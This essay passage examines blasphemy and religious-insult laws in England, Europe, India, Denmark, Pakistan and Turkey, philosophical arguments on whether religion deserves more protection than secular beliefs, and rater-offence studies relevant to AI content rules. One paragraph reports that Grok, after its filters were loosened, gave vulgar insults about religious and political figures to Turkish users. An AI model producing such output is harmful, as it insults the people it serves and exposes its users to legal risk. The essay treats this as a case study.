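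Southwark Crown Court reheard the case in October 2025 and acquitted him. In *Rex v Hamit Coskun* (2025), the court accepted that many Muslims may find the burning of a Quran desperately upsetting, but said that the criminal law "is not a mechanism that seeks to avoid people being upset". The court had to decide what the protest was likely to cause, regardless of what it actually caused. Coskun was alone, in daylight, at a recognised place for political protest, and he did not direct his words at any individual. The protest lasted two or three minutes, and nobody in the footage hurried away or crossed the road.

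The knife attack did not help the prosecution. The court distinguished anger from harassment, alarm or distress, and it was wary of criminalising one person's speech because another person responded with violence. The attacker may well have felt insulted, but Parliament had removed insulting words from the offence in 2013.

The High Court dismissed the prosecutors' appeal on 27 February 2026, so the acquittal stands. In *DPP v Coskun*, Warby and Obi (2026) held only that the Crown Court could rationally reach its conclusion on these facts, not that burning a Quran in public is always lawful. The Crown Court had suggested that people are more likely to feel distress at a protest outside a home or a place of worship.

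In *Hamit Coskun*, Evans (2026) welcomes the result but asks how prosecutors came to authorise such a flawed case. Evans campaigns for secularism, so he could be expected to oppose the prosecution. Still, Coskun spent a year as a defendant over conduct that the courts finally decided was not an offence, and someone planning a similar protest might not want to risk the same.

Sweden has no blasphemy law, but a court there convicted the activist Jade Sandberg of a hate crime for an attack on a Quran in Stockholm in 2024, as TRT Haber's *İsveç'te Kur'an-ı Kerim'e saldıran Sandberg nefret suçundan hüküm giydi* reports. A law that protects only people can still apply to the destruction of a book if judges think it was aimed at the book's readers.

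### What the European Court counted as an injury

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects both free expression and freedom of religion. In *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), a small art cinema in Innsbruck complained about the seizure of a film in which God, Christ and Mary agree with the Devil to punish humanity with syphilis. The cinema had announced six showings, but a prosecutor had the film seized before the first one at the request of the local Catholic diocese. The Court found no violation of free expression. It reasoned that religious freedom includes a right to respect for one's religious feelings, and that Austrian officials were better placed to judge what would offend Catholics, the majority in the region.

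Most of the offence in that case was bare-knowledge offence, which people felt from knowing the film was being shown rather than from seeing it. Letsas points out that the cinema was known for experimental work and charged for entry, so a devout Catholic was very unlikely to wander in by mistake. A warning sign would have protected anyone who did.

His objection to weighing religious feelings against free speech is aimed at this Court, whose reasoning he reconstructs roughly as follows:

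1. Offensive speech deserves protection if it contributes to public debate.
2. Gratuitous insults contribute nothing to public debate.
3. So free speech provides no reason against restricting them.
4. Preventing offence provides a reason to restrict them.
5. So the state may restrict them.

Letsas thinks the Court never argued for the fourth step. The Court assumed a right not to be insulted in one's religious beliefs, and he denies that any such right exists. Like a gratuitous insult to religion, a gratuitous insult to Manchester United adds nothing to public debate, yet football supporters have no right to have the state suppress it. He accepts that believers tend to get more upset than football supporters, but he thinks the degree of upset matters only if people already have a right not to be insulted. Showing that insulting believers is wrong would not be enough either, because cheating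 on a partner is also wrong and the partner has no right to have the state punish it.

The Court's test also requires officials to decide which insults are worth hearing. In *I.A. v. Turkey* (2005), the Court upheld a fine of about 16 dollars against the publisher of a novel it considered an abusive attack on Muhammad. In *Giniewski v. France* (2006), it sided with a writer who had linked a papal encyclical to the origins of the Holocaust, because he was making an argument. Under this test, an essayist has much more freedom than a novelist or a satirist. The three dissenting judges in the Austrian film case had warned that the authorities' own idea of progress would influence any decision about what contributes to progress in debate.

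In *E.S. v. Austria* (2018) the European Court relied more on public peace. The applicant had given seminars on Islam at an institute of the right-wing Freedom Party. She cited the account that Muhammad married a six-year-old and consummated the marriage when the girl was nine, and asked what to call this if not paedophilia. Austrian courts convicted her of disparaging religious doctrines. The European Court found no violation, holding that her statements threatened religious peace and hurt religious feelings. ASIL, an association of international lawyers, notes that the Court also relied on the Austrian courts' finding that her statements could stir up prejudice.

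Letsas would require a state that restricts speech to prevent violence to show a direct causal link between the two, but the Court did not. Global Health and Human Rights Database's *E.S. v. Austria* records that an undercover journalist attended two of the seminars. The case began with a complaint from the journalist's publication, not with a disturbance. A limerick about Muhammad's marriages has much the same subject as E.S.'s remark, so a user who published one in Austria might be committing an offence.

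In *Rabczewska v. Poland* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found by six votes to one that Poland had violated a pop singer's freedom of expression. Dorota Rabczewska, known as Doda, had said in an interview that she found dinosaurs more convincing than the Bible, which she said was written by people drunk on wine and smoking herbs. Two people complained, and a Polish court fined her 5,000 zlotys, then a little over 1,000 euros, for offending their religious feelings. The European Court found that the Polish courts had convicted her because her words offended the complainants, without showing that those words could stir up religious intolerance or disturb religious peace.

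The Court protected Christians in the Innsbruck case and again in *Wingrove v. United Kingdom* (1996), which concerned a video of a nun's erotic visions of Christ. The last two cases are therefore not enough to show that it protects Muhammad more than the Bible. The speakers, the tone and the quality of the national courts' reasoning all varied, and there are too few cases to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the religion concerned.

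### India, Denmark and the United Nations

India's law covers more religions than England's did, and Hindus, Muslims, Christians and Sikhs can all use it. In 1927 the colonial government made it a crime to insult the religion of any class of people with deliberate and malicious intent to outrage their religious feelings. India kept the offence when it replaced its colonial penal code in 2024, and the maximum sentence is now three years in prison.

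Denmark repealed its blasphemy law in 2017, then in December 2023 banned the improper treatment, in public or for wide circulation, of texts with major significance for a recognised religious community. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. The government said it was concerned about security after a series of Quran burnings had caused anger abroad and raised the threat of terrorism. The ban covers burning or tearing a book but not criticising it or drawing its prophet, so the cartoons in *Jyllands-Posten* would still be legal. Danish legislators accepted the risk of other people reacting with violence as a reason for the ban, though the English court in Coskun's case treated that reason with suspicion.

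| Law | Whose beliefs it covers | What makes the conduct criminal |
|---|---|---|
| England, blasphemy (until 2008) | Christians | Contemptuous or scurrilous treatment |
| England, religious hatred (2006) | People with any religion or none | Threatening words intended to stir up hatred |
| Ireland (2009 to 2020) | Any religion | Intended outrage among many followers |
| Austria | Religious communities established in the country | Insult likely to arouse "justified indignation" |
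| India | Any class of citizens with a religion | Deliberate and malicious insult to religious feelings |
| Denmark (2023) | Recognised religious communities | Improper treatment of an important text |

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, rejects most laws of this kind. Its General Comment 34 (2011), which Hale quotes, says that bans on disrespect for "a religion or other belief system" are incompatible with the treaty unless the speech advocates hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. It also rules out laws that favour one religion over another, or believers over non-believers. The Committee's comments are authoritative interpretations of the treaty, but no court can enforce them directly, and many countries that signed the treaty still have blasphemy laws.

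### Equal wording and unequal use

Pakistan inherited the 1927 offence from British India. In the 1980s its military government added life imprisonment for defiling the Quran and the death penalty for insulting Muhammad, with no equivalent for other faiths' books or founders. Christian Daily International's *Christian in Pakistan acquitted of blasphemy charge* (2026) reports that Dennis Albert, a Catholic in Lahore, went to jail in April 2024 after a Muslim accused him of desecrating pages of the Quran, and that a court acquitted him only in July 2026. One case can't establish a pattern, but in 2012 the European Parliament observed that states often use blasphemy laws to persecute or intimidate minorities.

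Even a law worded equally for all religions can favour some believers, because somebody has to start a case. In England, a determined campaigner revived an offence that the authorities had left unused for half a century and used it against a gay newspaper. In India, a Hindu activist's legal campaign led Penguin to withdraw Wendy Doniger's book *The Hindus* in 2014, although no court had found it unlawful. Groups with organised campaigners and money for lawyers can get more from such a law than equally offended groups without them. Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists may have been silent during the Law Commission's consultation because they lacked these resources, or they may have minded less.

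A law cannot always protect every group's religious feelings equally, because one group's creed may itself offend another. Ahmadis, for example, consider themselves Muslims, and many other Muslims find that claim deeply offensive. Pakistan has made it a crime for Ahmadis to call themselves Muslims, under a provision that also forbids them to outrage Muslims' religious feelings "in any manner whatsoever".

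Evidence that these laws encourage complaints is strongest in Pakistan. Rights groups there count only a handful of blasphemy cases before the laws changed in the 1980s and well over a thousand accused people since. The new laws made accusations more useful, including to people with private grudges, which could explain much of the increase. The increase doesn't confirm Simpson's conjecture that legal protection makes people feel offence more deeply, because accusations can rise even if people feel no more offended than before. In Ireland, by contrast, a broad law produced hardly any complaints. The two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which features of a law encourage complaints.

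None of these laws protects Marxism, veganism or conservatism, so the legal record doesn't test an offence-based rule that covers every belief system. Court reports also leave out the books that publishers declined and the jokes that comedians dropped, so it is impossible to compare how much speech each law prevented.

### When a model answers in every country

A newspaper in Innsbruck can learn Austrian law, but a company whose model answers users in Austria, India, Pakistan and the United States has to deal with all four countries' laws at once. At least one government has already acted against an AI system for religious insult.

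In July 2025 an update reportedly relaxed Grok's filters, and the chatbot gave vulgar replies to Turkish users who asked about political and religious figures. On 9 July a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's content in Turkey, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses* called the order a nationwide ban on the chatbot, but Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) agrees with Reuters that it was narrower and says it involved about 50 posts. Prosecutors also opened an investigation, which Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X’s AI chatbot Grok amid criminal probe* describes as the country's first legal action against an AI chatbot.

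The prosecutors named three targets of insult: President Erdoğan, the prophet Muhammad and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the secular founder of the republic. The state was therefore protecting political figures alongside a religious one, but it had chosen to honour all of them. The case also concerned public posts on the social network X, and a court can identify and block such posts one at a time. If a model writes the same insult in a private chat, the authorities have no post to block and may have to act against the whole service or the user.

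A developer could apply the strictest law everywhere. Users in London would then lose the limerick about Muhammad because of laws in Islamabad, while the limerick about Marx would stay available in both cities. The Oversight Board's tests suggest that something similar already happens with political satire, since several models were more reluctant to mock rulers who punish criticism even when the user was in Australia. The developer could instead follow each country's law, which would keep the Muhammad limerick available in London. But the model would then treat beliefs as unequally as each legislature does, and it would help a Pakistani atheist less than a British one. If the developer ignored local law, a court might block the service, and users who published the verse could go to prison.

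Obeying local law can also mean taking sides within a religion. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, reports that Turkey has given its Presidency of Religious Affairs the power to ban Quran translations that the office considers inconsistent with the basic characteristics of Islam. A model that followed such a ban would have to withhold a Muslim's translation because it did not fit the government's view of Islam.

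## Do religious beliefs deserve more protection than moral and political ones?

Laws against insulting religion don't cover Marxists or vegans, and neither does Meta's list of protected characteristics. The exclusion may be mostly habit, since states punished blasphemy long before anyone wrote content rules. But some people argue that religion is different, and their best arguments don't depend on any religion being true.

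### Religion as identity and attachment

The sociologist Tariq Modood thinks that for many members of British minorities, religion works more like ethnicity than a set of opinions. In *Moderate secularism, religion as identity and respect for religion* (2010), he cites a 2001 government survey in which 17% of white respondents called religion important to their self-identity, compared with 44% of black and 61% of South Asian respondents. An earlier survey found people who valued their religious identity but did nothing distinctively religious. A man who never prays may still hear "Muslims are backward" as a remark about himself. Telling him that he is fine but most Muslims are a problem may not help, because he would have to accept that view of Muslims to fit in.

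A common reply is that people choose their religion but not their race. Modood answers that this contrast fails because people also have a say in what their ethnic identity means to them. That seems too quick, since a black woman can decide how much being black matters to her but can't stop being black, whereas people do leave religions. Still, people who leave can lose their families, and strangers who go by a former Muslim's name will keep treating her as a Muslim.

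In *Religious Reason and Secular Affect*, the anthropologist Saba Mahmood (2009) argues instead that the Danish cartoons of Muhammad hurt Muslims because they damaged a relationship that helps make believers who they are, rather than because they broke a rule against pictures. Many of the Muslims she interviewed condemned the violent protests but described something like grief. A man in his sixties in Cairo told her that he would have felt less wounded if the target had been his own parents. Mahmood explains that devout Muslims try to live as Muhammad did, down to how he dressed, ate, slept and walked. She compares their bond with him to what Aristotle called *schesis*, a close living relation, which one ancient commentator illustrated with parent and child, master and disciple, and lovers.

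Liberals often respond that a drawing is only a drawing. Colonial missionaries taught much the same lesson to people who found divine power in objects. Mahmood thinks the liberal response assumes that religion consists of accepting propositions, an idea that scholars trace to Protestant Christianity. If she is right, a rule that treats attacks on beliefs as harmless suits religions built around doctrine better than others.

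This is probably the best reason to treat the Muhammad limerick differently from the one about Marx, since few Marxists try to eat and sleep as Marx did. But it doesn't support protecting religion in general, because a Protestant who accepts a creed may have no such bond with anyone a limerick could mock. Many Catholics do have one with the Virgin Mary. In *Is Secularism Too Western?*, Urbanski (2022) compares disputes over pictures of Muhammad and Mary, and finds that the Eastern European context shows both the potential and the limits of Mahmood's account. One difficulty is that in a mostly Catholic country, the people appealing to a wounded attachment may also control the courts.

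Mahmood doubts that law can repair this kind of injury, and she doesn't ask for a ban. She thinks courts charged with keeping public order tend to side with the majority, as the European Court of Human Rights did with Catholics in Austria and Muslims in Turkey. Her account contains no workable rule for legislators, though it does give writers a reason to hesitate before mocking Muhammad.

### Mockery as hostility to a minority

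The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh did want a law. After the controversy over *The Satanic Verses*, he proposed an offence of communal libel, which Oxford University Press' *The Rushdie Affair* (2019), a case study for students, sets out. Parekh argued that a person's self-respect depends partly on how others regard their community, so the statement that all Indians are devious demeans every Indian. He would protect a group that meets three conditions:

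1. Its members are easy to distinguish from the rest of society.
2. They identify with the group so closely that they would take an attack on it as an attack on themselves.
3. The group is particularly exposed to discrimination and stereotyping.

Mocking a religion can be a way of libelling such a group. Modood, whom Mahmood quotes, compares the Danish cartoons with an imaginary cartoon of Moses as a crooked financier, which everybody would read as a comment on Jews. In *They do not vilify our ideas, they vilify us*, the Australian writer Shakira Hussein argues that racists increasingly express themselves in religious terms. She points out that committed atheists also suffer anti-Muslim hostility because of an Arabic name or a "middle-eastern appearance"; this hostility can't be an objection to their theology.

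Parekh's conditions don't mention religion, though. Muslims in Denmark probably meet all three, while Danish Lutherans fail the third because they are the majority. Roma people could qualify without sharing a faith. American communists in the 1950s arguably failed only the first, because they looked like everyone else. The argument therefore supports protecting vulnerable groups, only some of which are religious.

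A communal libel law would also give power to whoever speaks for the group. Some Muslims welcomed Rushdie's novel as a chance to rethink their religion. The philosopher Will Kymlicka, who supports many rights for minorities, objected that people would have used such a law to punish Rushdie for apostasy, or leaving the faith. A content rule could similarly lead a model to refuse an ex-Muslim who asks for a limerick about the religion she grew up in, even though the rule was meant to protect people like her.

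Many countries already ban comparable libels on racial groups. Critics of Parekh who support those bans have to explain why religious groups should be treated differently. They usually answer that religions, unlike races, have doctrines, which people must be free to attack. That answer works only if attacks on a religion's doctrines can be distinguished from attacks on its followers.

### Is the line between beliefs and believers real?

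In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron distinguishes attacks on believers from attacks on their beliefs. He defends laws against hate speech as a way to protect people's dignity, by which he means their basic standing as equals in society. He doesn't think these laws should protect beliefs or feelings. Members of a minority should be able to go to work or take their children to school without wondering whether others accept their right to be there. A poster telling Muslims to get out undermines that assurance. An insult to Muhammad normally does not, however much it hurts, because a Muslim's standing as a citizen doesn't depend on what her neighbours think of her prophet.

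His argument has a gap that affects where the line falls. According to Billingham and Bonotti, the legal scholar Eric Barendt finds it unclear whether Waldron thinks hate speech *causes* harm to people's standing or *is* that harm. Barendt considers only the causal version defensible, and it requires evidence, which could be unwelcome to Waldron. If researchers found that a steady stream of jokes about Muhammad made employers less willing to hire Muslims, the jokes would also threaten Muslims' standing, even though none of them mentioned a living Muslim.

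Other critics think that insulting a belief cannot be separated from insulting the person who holds it. Mondal (2016), in *Articles of Faith*, recalls Lord Hunt's objection during Parliament's debate on the religious hatred law that if somebody insults his beliefs, "I can perfectly well argue that they insult me too". The philosopher Hossein Dabbagh, in *The Ethics of the Insulted*, defends a right to ridicule beliefs but accepts much of Hunt's point, since calling a belief ridiculous suggests that whoever holds it is not very bright. He thinks that weightier rights can override the right to ridicule, and that people who feel insulted may insult the speaker in return but may not resort to violence.

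Mondal's own objection, which builds on Mahmood's work, is that someone who calls Muhammad a paedophile is abusing Muslims through a figure they love rather than criticising anything they believe. This is convincing when a man shouts the word at a woman in a headscarf, but it is weaker as a general claim, and Mahmood's account helps to show why. If devout Muslims treat Muhammad's conduct as a model for their own, then it matters whether his conduct deserves imitation, and his marriages are relevant to that. Joseph Smith's marriages raise the same question for Mormons. The question is about what believers hold, even when a critic puts it cruelly.

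Hussein is more confident than Mondal that the line "exists and can be clearly defined". She defends a tribunal's ruling against Catch the Fire Ministries, an evangelical group in the Australian state of Victoria. The group had claimed that Islam permits Muslims to lie to spread their religion, so even friendly Muslims might be part of a plot to take over the country. Hussein is right that this is an attack on persons, because it gives listeners a reason to distrust every Muslim, whatever that person does. But in 2006, after she wrote, Victoria's Court of Appeal overturned the ruling, partly because the tribunal had confused hatred of Muslims' beliefs with hatred of Muslims, even though it had held a full hearing and had a statute to guide it.

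The line is therefore as blurred for politics as it is for religion. Hunt himself spoke of people who share "a religion or ideology", and "Only a fool could believe it" insults a Marxist in the same way it insults a Mormon. If the overlap justifies protecting Mormonism from ridicule, it also justifies protecting Marxism, unless there is some other reason to treat them differently.

### Duties that believers can't set aside

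Religious beliefs might deserve more protection because religion binds people in a way that other convictions don't. A believer who thinks God has commanded something can't give it up for convenience, as she might give up coffee for tea, and she may think that her eternal fate depends on it. Someone who mocks her belief treats it as a taste, when she experiences it as an order.

In *Why Tolerate Religion?* (2013), the American legal philosopher Brian Leiter argued that none of religion's distinguishing features gives it a stronger claim to toleration than other matters of conscience. He identified religion by a combination of these features. It makes categorical demands, which followers must obey whatever they want, insulates some beliefs from ordinary standards of evidence, and offers consolation for suffering and death. Secular moralities also make categorical demands, and people find consolation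 elsewhere. Insulation from evidence is not a merit, and Leiter thought that combining it with categorical demands gave some cause for worry.

He illustrated the unfairness with two boys who each want to carry a knife at school. One is a Sikh, whose religion requires a ceremonial dagger. The other comes from a rural family where fathers have passed a knife to their sons for generations, and it is central to his identity. Courts may exempt the Sikh boy from the school's ban but would not exempt the other boy, even if his knife matters just as much to him.

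Leiter was writing about exemptions from laws, and a person can reject those and still think that mocking religion is especially wrong. His definition is also open to Mahmood's complaint about liberals, that they put too much weight on belief and too little on practice. But the example of the two boys is still a problem for any defence based on how strongly a commitment binds someone.

In *Liberalism's Religion* (2017), the political theorist Cécile Laborde argues that "religion" covers several things that matter for different reasons, including duties of conscience, social identities, whole ways of life and doctrines that outsiders can't assess. She thinks the law should protect whichever feature matters in a given case, and that secular convictions often share it. A secular pacifist, for instance, has duties of conscience. On this approach, anyone writing a content rule to protect religion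 would have to say which feature the rule is meant to protect, and then extend the protection to everyone else who has it.

American lawmakers faced a similar choice in 1789. Mondal recounts that James Madison's first draft of the First Amendment protected "the full and equal rights of conscience", but the final text protects only the free exercise of religion. Mondal quotes the legal scholar Michael McConnell, who warns against the broader wording: "To protect everything is to protect nothing." Mondal suggests that the free speech clause may have been left to cover secular conscience. During the Vietnam War, the Supreme Court extended the exemption from military service for religious pacifists to men with deeply held moral objections. One of them, Elliott Welsh, had crossed out the word "religious" on his application form. The Court based its decision on the strength of his conviction rather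 than its source.

Modood offers a different kind of reason, that religion is good in itself. He compares it to music and science, which people can value without being musical or scientific. His father, a devout Muslim, sent him to Christian assemblies at school and told him to say to himself "no, he is not" whenever anyone called Jesus the Son of God. This is an attractive example of respect between faiths. But people also joke about opera and physics without threatening either, so the comparison with music and science doesn't show that religion needs protection from ridicule. A state that protected religion for this reason would also be ranking one kind of good life above others, which liberal neutrality forbids.

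### Four people who are not religious

The arguments so far rely on four supposed differences between religious and secular convictions: depth, unchosen membership, vulnerability and a link to violence. The table applies each to four people without a religion.

| Claimed difference | Committed vegan | Secular pacifist | Communist | Atheist in a devout society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Often deep; affects every meal | Deep enough for some to accept prison | Often deep; some devote their lives to the party | Varies, but some give up their families over it |
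| Unchosen membership | Rare, apart from vegans' children | Sometimes a family tradition | Sometimes a family tradition | Born into a community that may not let them leave |
| Vulnerability | Usually slight | High in wartime | Extreme under some governments, none where communists rule | Often high |
| Link to violence | Weak | Mostly as victims | As victims and as perpetrators | Mostly as victims |

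Some people hold secular beliefs more deeply than others hold religious ones. A Catholic who goes to church only at Christmas may care less about the Pope than a vegan cares about slaughterhouses.

Whether membership is chosen separates religious beliefs from moral and political ones more clearly, because most people get their religion from their parents and many states record it. But people also inherit politics, and a vegan who thinks killing animals is murder can't drop that conviction at will any more than a devout Muslim can drop his.

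Vulnerability depends on where people live. In 1965 and 1966, the Indonesian army and its allies killed at least half a million people as communists or suspected communists, while communists governed China. Christians are vulnerable in Pakistan but dominant in Poland. A global rule that treats every religion as vulnerable and every ideology as safe will often be wrong.

If people are attacked for a belief, that is a reason to protect them, whatever the belief is. If some believers attack their critics, a developer or a government may have practical reasons for caution, but it would be odd to say that the belief therefore *deserves* more protection. In Bangladesh in 2015, Islamist extremists hacked the atheist writer Avijit Roy to death. A rule that protected Islam but not atheism, on the grounds that mocking Islam is dangerous, would favour the attackers' religion over their victim's atheism.

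Reverence for something sacred does closely track the line between religious beliefs and moral or political ones. Marxists may admire Marx, but few of them think he has supernatural authority. It is hard, though, to turn this reverence into a reason for extra protection that outsiders can accept. Anyone who writes a rule protecting Muhammad because he is a prophet has endorsed a religious doctrine. They could instead protect him because Muslims are devoted to him, but then the reason is the depth of that attachment, and other people have deep attachments too.

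### British equality law and the Grainger criteria

British equality law had to decide in practice which secular convictions resemble religion. The Equality Act 2010 makes "religion or belief" a protected characteristic, and it counts philosophical beliefs as well as the lack of a religion or belief. The leading case began when Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at the property company Grainger, claimed that he had lost his job because of his belief in a moral duty to prevent climate change. The Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled in 2009 that such a belief could qualify, and set out what are now called the Grainger criteria:

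1. The person must genuinely hold the belief.
2. It must be a belief, not an opinion based on the information currently available.
3. It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
4. It must be cogent, serious, cohesive and important to a certain level.
5. It must be worthy of respect in a democratic society, be compatible with human dignity and not conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

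Claimants have since tested many beliefs against these criteria.

| Belief | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic socialism | Olivier (2013) | Qualified |
| Ethical veganism | Casamitjana (2020) | Qualified |
| Sex is biological and cannot change | Forstater (2021) | Qualified on appeal |
| Anti-Zionism | Miller (2024) | Qualified |
| Vegetarianism | Conisbee (2019) | Failed: a lifestyle choice that people make for many different reasons |
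| Support for Rangers football club | McClung (2022) | Failed: closer to a lifestyle choice than a philosophical belief |
| English nationalism hostile to Islam | Thomas (2024) | Failed the fifth criterion |

Most of these rulings came from employment tribunals, whose decisions don't bind later tribunals. Each also concerned one claimant's version of the belief, so a vegetarian with a more systematic philosophy might succeed. In Nicholson's case, the judge suggested that Marxism and free-market capitalism could qualify for protection, but that support for a political party might not.

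The criteria show that a legal system can protect serious secular convictions as well as religious ones without protecting every opinion. But the fifth criterion makes the law less neutral, because judges must decide which beliefs deserve respect. The appeal judgment in Maya Forstater's case limited this problem by excluding only beliefs akin to Nazism or totalitarianism. Her first tribunal had rejected her belief under the same criterion, so judges can disagree about how to apply it.

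When a belief qualifies for protection under the Equality Act, the people who hold it are protected from discrimination, but others may still criticise it. An employer may not sack Jordi Casamitjana for being an ethical vegan, but anybody may publish a book calling veganism absurd. The main exception is harassment at work. A vegan may have a claim if colleagues mock his convictions until the workplace becomes hostile or degrading, provided it is reasonable to see their conduct as having that effect. Parliament left religion and belief out of the Act's ban on harassing customers, so a bookshop doesn't break that ban by stocking satire that upsets customers by mocking their beliefs.

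Northern Ireland's employment law goes further on politics, and has protected political opinion alongside religious belief since the 1970s, because employers in a divided society could use either one to exclude people from the other community. The protection did not depend on unionism resembling a religion.

### Protecting more beliefs or fewer

If religion has no special claim to protection, a rule can treat beliefs equally either by protecting all belief systems from ridicule as much as it protects religion, or by no longer protecting religion from ridicule.

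Extending the protection of religious beliefs to moral and political ones would do great harm in politics if it were enforced as a rule. Jones's principle of respect covers any belief people cherish, so it could seem to support the extension, but Jones offers it as a guide to conscience. In Index on Censorship's *Words and Deeds*, the writer Kenan Malik quotes Modood's view that people who want to share a political space without conflict must accept mutual limits on how they criticise one another's fundamental beliefs. Malik replies that there is no free speech without the ability to offend religious and cultural sensibilities. Modood's proposal has some appeal for neighbours of different faiths, but it would be disastrous between political parties, because elections depend on people attacking each other's fundamental beliefs, often rudely.

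Those in power would gain most from a rule that protected political beliefs as strongly as religious ones. A government that rules in the name of Marxism, nationalism or the free market could treat jokes about its policies as attacks on a protected belief. Turkish prosecutors did something similar when they investigated Grok for insulting Atatürk as well as Muhammad.

Protecting only religion and leaving politics open does not avoid the problem either, because the two overlap. Churches campaign on abortion, and clerics govern Iran. If a Christian party and a secular party disagree about divorce, a rule that protects only Christian doctrine from ridicule helps the Christian party in an election.

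Withdrawing the protection avoids these problems but creates others. The man in Cairo would have no protection from an injury he considers worse than an insult to his parents, and some people would use the freedom to mock Islam as cover for contempt towards Muslims. A rule against attacks on people would catch only the clearest cases of this contempt.

Protecting people from attack for their beliefs doesn't require protecting the beliefs themselves from mockery. British law now comes fairly close to protecting more people and fewer beliefs, since it protects vegans from discrimination at work but allows anyone to mock veganism. A content rule could likewise add political and moral convictions to its list of protected characteristics while leaving every doctrine open to mockery. Whoever writes the rule would then have to decide how to treat statements such as "Conservatives are liars" and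 "Nazis are scum", which attack people for their politics and which many people regard as ordinary speech. The rule could prohibit only threats and calls to exclude people, but then it would also allow "Catholics are scum". Or it could deny protection to Nazis, as the fifth Grainger criterion does, but then somebody would have to decide which other creeds to treat the same way.

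## What happens when some groups report more offence than others?

Under an offence-based rule, somebody has to judge which verses are seriously offensive, and developers leave much of that judgement to paid raters. If Muslims report offence more readily than vegans, the model might protect Muslims more, but it could also protect them less, depending on how many raters are Muslims and how the developer combines their answers.

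### Jokes about one's own religion and other people's

Few researchers have asked believers to rate mockery of their own religion. In *Does religion shape people's sense of humour?*, Ott and Schweizer (2018) did so with 24 jokes and cartoons, 18 of them about Christianity, Islam or Judaism. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays for small online tasks, and kept 783 of 1,077 surveys after quality checks. Muslims marked 24% of the jokes as offensive, Hindus 20%, Christians 18% and atheists 4%.

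Those totals combine jokes about everyone, so the highest figure, for Muslims, doesn't show that they are the most easily offended group. Ott and Schweizer also compared three irreverent jokes about Christianity with three about Islam. The table gives the share of answers in which each group called the jokes offensive.

| | Jokes about Christianity | Jokes about Islam |
|---|---|---|
| Christians | 44% | 15% |
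| Muslims | 28% | 47% |

Christians and Muslims were about equally likely to take offence at jokes about their own religion. They differed mainly over jokes about the other religion, but this comparison is imperfect because Muslims also revere Jesus and Mary. A joke about Mary offended 35% of Muslims and 37% of Christians.

This casts doubt on the assumption that Muslims are more sensitive about their faith than Christians are, but the survey can't settle the question. The jokes about the two religions were not matched, and in one of those about Islam a cleric boasts that his religion tolerates suicide bombers, which is partly an attack on Muslims. The comparison also leaves out a Charlie Hebdo cartoon of the Trinity having sex. It offended 56% of Christians, which is higher than the percentage of Muslims offended by any joke. Only 57 Muslims took part. Nearly all were under 40, most were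 politically liberal, and about half lived in India.

The figure for atheists is even less informative, since none of the jokes made fun of atheism. The joke that most offended them was about the Holocaust. Hindus marked a fifth of the jokes as offensive, although none was about Hinduism. The survey therefore doesn't show how either group would react to mockery of its own convictions.

### Ratings of AI output and online comments

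People who rate AI output also differ by group, though usually not by much. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes the DIVE dataset, for which 637 people in the United States and Britain rated how harmful they found 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. The raters came in nearly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. The chance that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a White rater was 0.57, and the chance that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

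Differences of this size can still change the outcome for borderline images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety checks with five raters per image. Of the 450 images in the bias category, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that the remaining raters would have passed. Fifty of the images concerned religion, but the researchers didn't record the raters' own religion, so the data can't show whether Muslims objected more than others to the image for the prompt "muslim drinking".

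The differences between groups look even smaller in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each scored the same 150 requests to an AI model for harmfulness. The raters' traits, including education, politics and experience of online abuse, explained about 2% of the variation in scores, while the content of the requests explained 27%. How important religion was to a rater was not a significant predictor of their scores. *Who and What?* (2026) similarly found that no single rater characteristic was a reliable predictor in two datasets of rated text, although age and political ideology mattered in combination.

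An older and much larger survey did find a strong effect of religion. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, had 17,280 Americans rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Other things being equal, the odds of finding a comment toxic were 1.84 times as high for people who called religion very important as for people who called it unimportant. If a non-religious person flagged 20% of the comments, an otherwise similar devout person would flag about 32%.

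The two results may be compatible, because a sample of 100 people can easily miss an effect that shows up among 17,280, and the studies used different materials. Religious raters in the larger survey were especially likely to label toxic comments as profane or threatening, so some of the effect may be dislike of swearing rather than belief-based offence. Kumar and colleagues asked people how important religion was to them, but not which religion they belonged to.

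Countries differ as well, but individuals within them differ far more. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, 2023) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive social media comments were on a scale from 0 to 4. The average rating was 1.19 in Arab countries and 0.80 in both Oceania and a region centred on China. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation, those between countries for 2.9% and those between regions for 0.7%. People who cared more about purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination) tended to give higher ratings than others in their country.

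*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) used the same data and found that regions disagreed most about comments mentioning groups such as Christians, Muslims and Jews. Most raters in Latin America found a jibe about a "child predator Christian" offensive, but most in North America and the Arab countries did not.

A rater's group is a weak guide to that rater's judgement. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gathered ratings of AI answers to questions about gender from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They measured agreement within groups on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement about toxicity was 0.33 among conservatives and only 0.44 among Black raters, the group that agreed most.

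None of these studies had Christians, Muslims, atheists and Marxists rate AI-written mockery of their own beliefs, so they don't provide the ratings that an offence-based rule for the five limericks would need.

### From ratings to refusals

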